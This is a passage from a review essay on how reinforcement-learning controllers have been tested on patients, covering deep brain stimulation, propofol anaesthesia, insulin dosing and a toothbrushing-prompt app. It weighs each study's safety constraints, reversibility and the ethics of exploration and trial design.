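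That ceiling allowed Gao and colleagues to vary treatment at random, which the insulin teams did not do. Early in the study, they gave patients random amplitudes between a lower bound, chosen for safety and comfort, and the clinician's setting, so that the policy would have varied data to learn from. After each monthly visit, they retrained the policies on all the data recorded so far, selected the most promising by off-policy evaluation, and tested two to four of them at the next visit. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes under close clinical supervision, and the team ran a session of ordinary stimulation between any two RL sessions.

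Over about 15 hours of testing, the RL policies used 20 to 55 per cent less stimulation energy than the constant setting. Most comparisons of tremor, hand speed, beta amplitude and patients' own ratings showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues call this non-inferior control, but a test on four people can easily miss a real worsening. Unlike Ying and colleagues, they set no non-inferiority margin in advance, so the energy saving is much better established than the claim that symptoms were no worse.

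Gao and colleagues also checked off-policy evaluation against real patients, which is rare. For each participant, they predicted how six policies would perform and compared the predictions with the results in the clinic. Their method learned a model of the patient that also predicted tremor, hand speed and ratings at the end of a session. It generally ranked the policies better than two established methods that reweight past data. The monthly visits made this possible, since the researchers could use each new round of data to correct mistakes in the last.

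### Propofol, and a network that learned by imitation

*Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) describes an RL controller that gave healthy volunteers propofol, a drug that makes people unconscious for surgery and can kill within minutes. The controller had learned on simulated patients. Its task was to keep the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from brain waves, close to a target. It could choose only from a fixed set of infusion rates, which capped the rate but did not guarantee that the volunteer would tolerate it.

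Too much propofol can stop a person's breathing, but anaesthetists supervised the sessions and could stop the infusion and take over the volunteer's breathing until the drug wore off, which it soon does. Moore and colleagues reported more accurate and stable control than earlier publications had reported for other controllers. However, they did not randomise volunteers between controllers, and healthy volunteers who are not having surgery are easier to keep stable than most surgical patients. The study shows that a team can test an RL policy with a dangerous drug if someone present can undo its errors.

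A more recent trial is not strong evidence for RL in insulin pumps, although it appears to be. In a randomised crossover trial by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, people with type 1 diabetes used both a neural-network controller and an established one based on model predictive control. Time in range was 86.1 per cent with the network and 87.5 per cent with the established controller, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9 and 1.8 per cent, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the computation.

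The network's designers at the University of Virginia trained it to imitate the established controller's doses rather than using RL. Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel under supervision. The trial is evidence that a neural network can run a pump for a day, which removes one worry about RL policies, since they are usually neural networks too. It provides little evidence about the greater worry that an RL policy may find doses no established controller would have chosen.

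Gao and colleagues trained small networks to imitate their larger RL policies so that the stimulator's software could compute each action quickly. A pump maker could do the same with an insulin policy that had already passed its trials. The smaller network would need less computation, but it would also reproduce any dangerous doses from the original policy.

### When a mistake is only a text message

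The third trial in the review concerns men who leak urine after prostate surgery. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they developed to personalise these men's rehabilitation and tested in a pilot study. Pelvic floor training and bladder diaries are established treatments, but many patients don't keep them up. A poorly chosen exercise plan may slow a man's recovery but is unlikely to make him critically ill.

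Oralytics, a US trial for people at risk of dental disease, went further and let the algorithm keep learning while people used it. Each participant received an electric toothbrush that recorded brushing and an app that could send prompts. The algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a prompt, and it updated every week using data from all participants.

The designers still restricted how often the algorithm could send prompts. It made two decisions a day, so a participant could receive at most two prompts a day. The reward included a deduction for prompts likely to tire a participant out, which is a soft constraint. The probability of sending a prompt also had to stay between 20 and 80 per cent, so over 140 decisions a participant could expect between 28 and 112 prompts, whatever the algorithm had learned. This range kept enough randomness in the data for researchers to later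 compare sending a prompt with not sending one.

If part of the software failed, the system switched to simpler rules the team had set in advance, and automatic checks alerted staff to problems. The phone also stored a schedule of future prompts, because it could collect a new schedule only when the participant opened the app. Participants who rarely opened the app could therefore keep receiving prompts from an outdated policy, and they may have been the ones who most needed a better one.

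The worst known fault was an engineering error that harmed the research but not the participants. The data of 7 of the 79 participants were saved incorrectly, so the researchers had to exclude those people from their analysis. A similar error in an insulin controller that learned from all patients' data could change the doses of patients whose own records were correct.

The same probability rule would be unacceptable for insulin dosing. A pump that had to choose the apparently worse of two doses at least 20 per cent of the time would do so about 58 times a day. This might do no harm if the doses differed by only a hundredth of a unit, but the controller would then learn almost nothing from the comparison.

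### Does one bad action decide what is allowed?

The harm that one bad action could do only partly explains whether an algorithm is allowed to learn on people. It explains why Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, may experiment every day while RL-DITR's insulin policy has to wait for a doctor's approval. But it doesn't fit the other studies well. Researchers ran the propofol study even though one badly chosen infusion could kill an unattended volunteer, and Gao and colleagues gave random stimulation to people with a serious illness.

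In both cases, the danger of a mistake depended on how much harm would remain after someone noticed it and responded. Anaesthetists were watching the volunteers, and the research staff could restore a patient's usual stimulation. Mistakes with insulin are harder to correct because nobody can remove a dose, although a hospital patient can eat or receive glucose if a test detects the fall in blood glucose in time. The 16 patients in the trial of RL-DITR also wore continuous glucose sensors, but the team did not activate the alarms or use the readings to guide treatment. Low glucose between finger-prick tests could therefore have gone unnoticed until the patient felt unwell.

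Small harms can also add up. A hundred unnecessary prompts may persuade someone to delete the app, and the algorithm then can't help them. The harm from an error also depends on who receives it. A reminder to brush their teeth carries little risk for almost anyone, but a message to someone in a suicidal crisis could do serious harm.

A better test would therefore be how bad the worst plausible action is, how soon someone would notice it, and whether they could reverse it. By that test, an RL policy for insulin could reasonably learn between hospital visits, as the stimulation policies did, long before anyone let it experiment with every dose.

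### Protecting participants and withholding better care

Exploration calls for caution because a patient who receives an unusual dose so that the policy can learn from it takes the risk, while most of the benefit goes to future patients. Frost and colleagues argue that exploring potentially harmful treatments can't be justified outside a formal trial. A trial requires consent and independent ethical review, and it can have rules for stopping early. Consent has limits, though, because patients can't judge a risk that the researchers can't estimate.

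One argument for faster trials is that patients already bear risks from current care. According to Ying and colleagues, fewer than a third of people who take insulin for type 2 diabetes reach their treatment goals, and specialists are scarce. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, RL-DITR's doses were closer to the specialists' choices than junior doctors' doses were. If RL-DITR is really better than the junior doctor on duty, withholding it also harms patients, although nobody will record their high glucose as an injury caused by delay.

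Doctors also experiment when they set a brain stimulator by trial and error or adjust insulin after seeing the effect of the previous day's dose. An algorithm that tries only settings a careful doctor might try, and records every result, may expose patients to no more risk than this and give the next doctor more to learn from.

This is a strong argument for running trials, but it doesn't justify skipping them, because trials are needed to find out whether the controller is better than current care. The evidence so far is thin. The comparison with junior doctors measured agreement with experts, not patients' health, and the randomised trial found no significant advantage over senior doctors. The trial did not compare the system with care on the overstretched general wards where the case for using it is strongest.

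A randomised trial in those wards could address both concerns. Patients would receive either usual care or doses from a fixed policy, with the dose caps, extra glucose checks and stopping rule needed when any policy is first tried on patients. Between stages, the team could retrain the policy and repeat its safety checks before treating new patients. This would be slower than updating the policy after every dose, but no patient would receive a dose chosen only to learn its effect.
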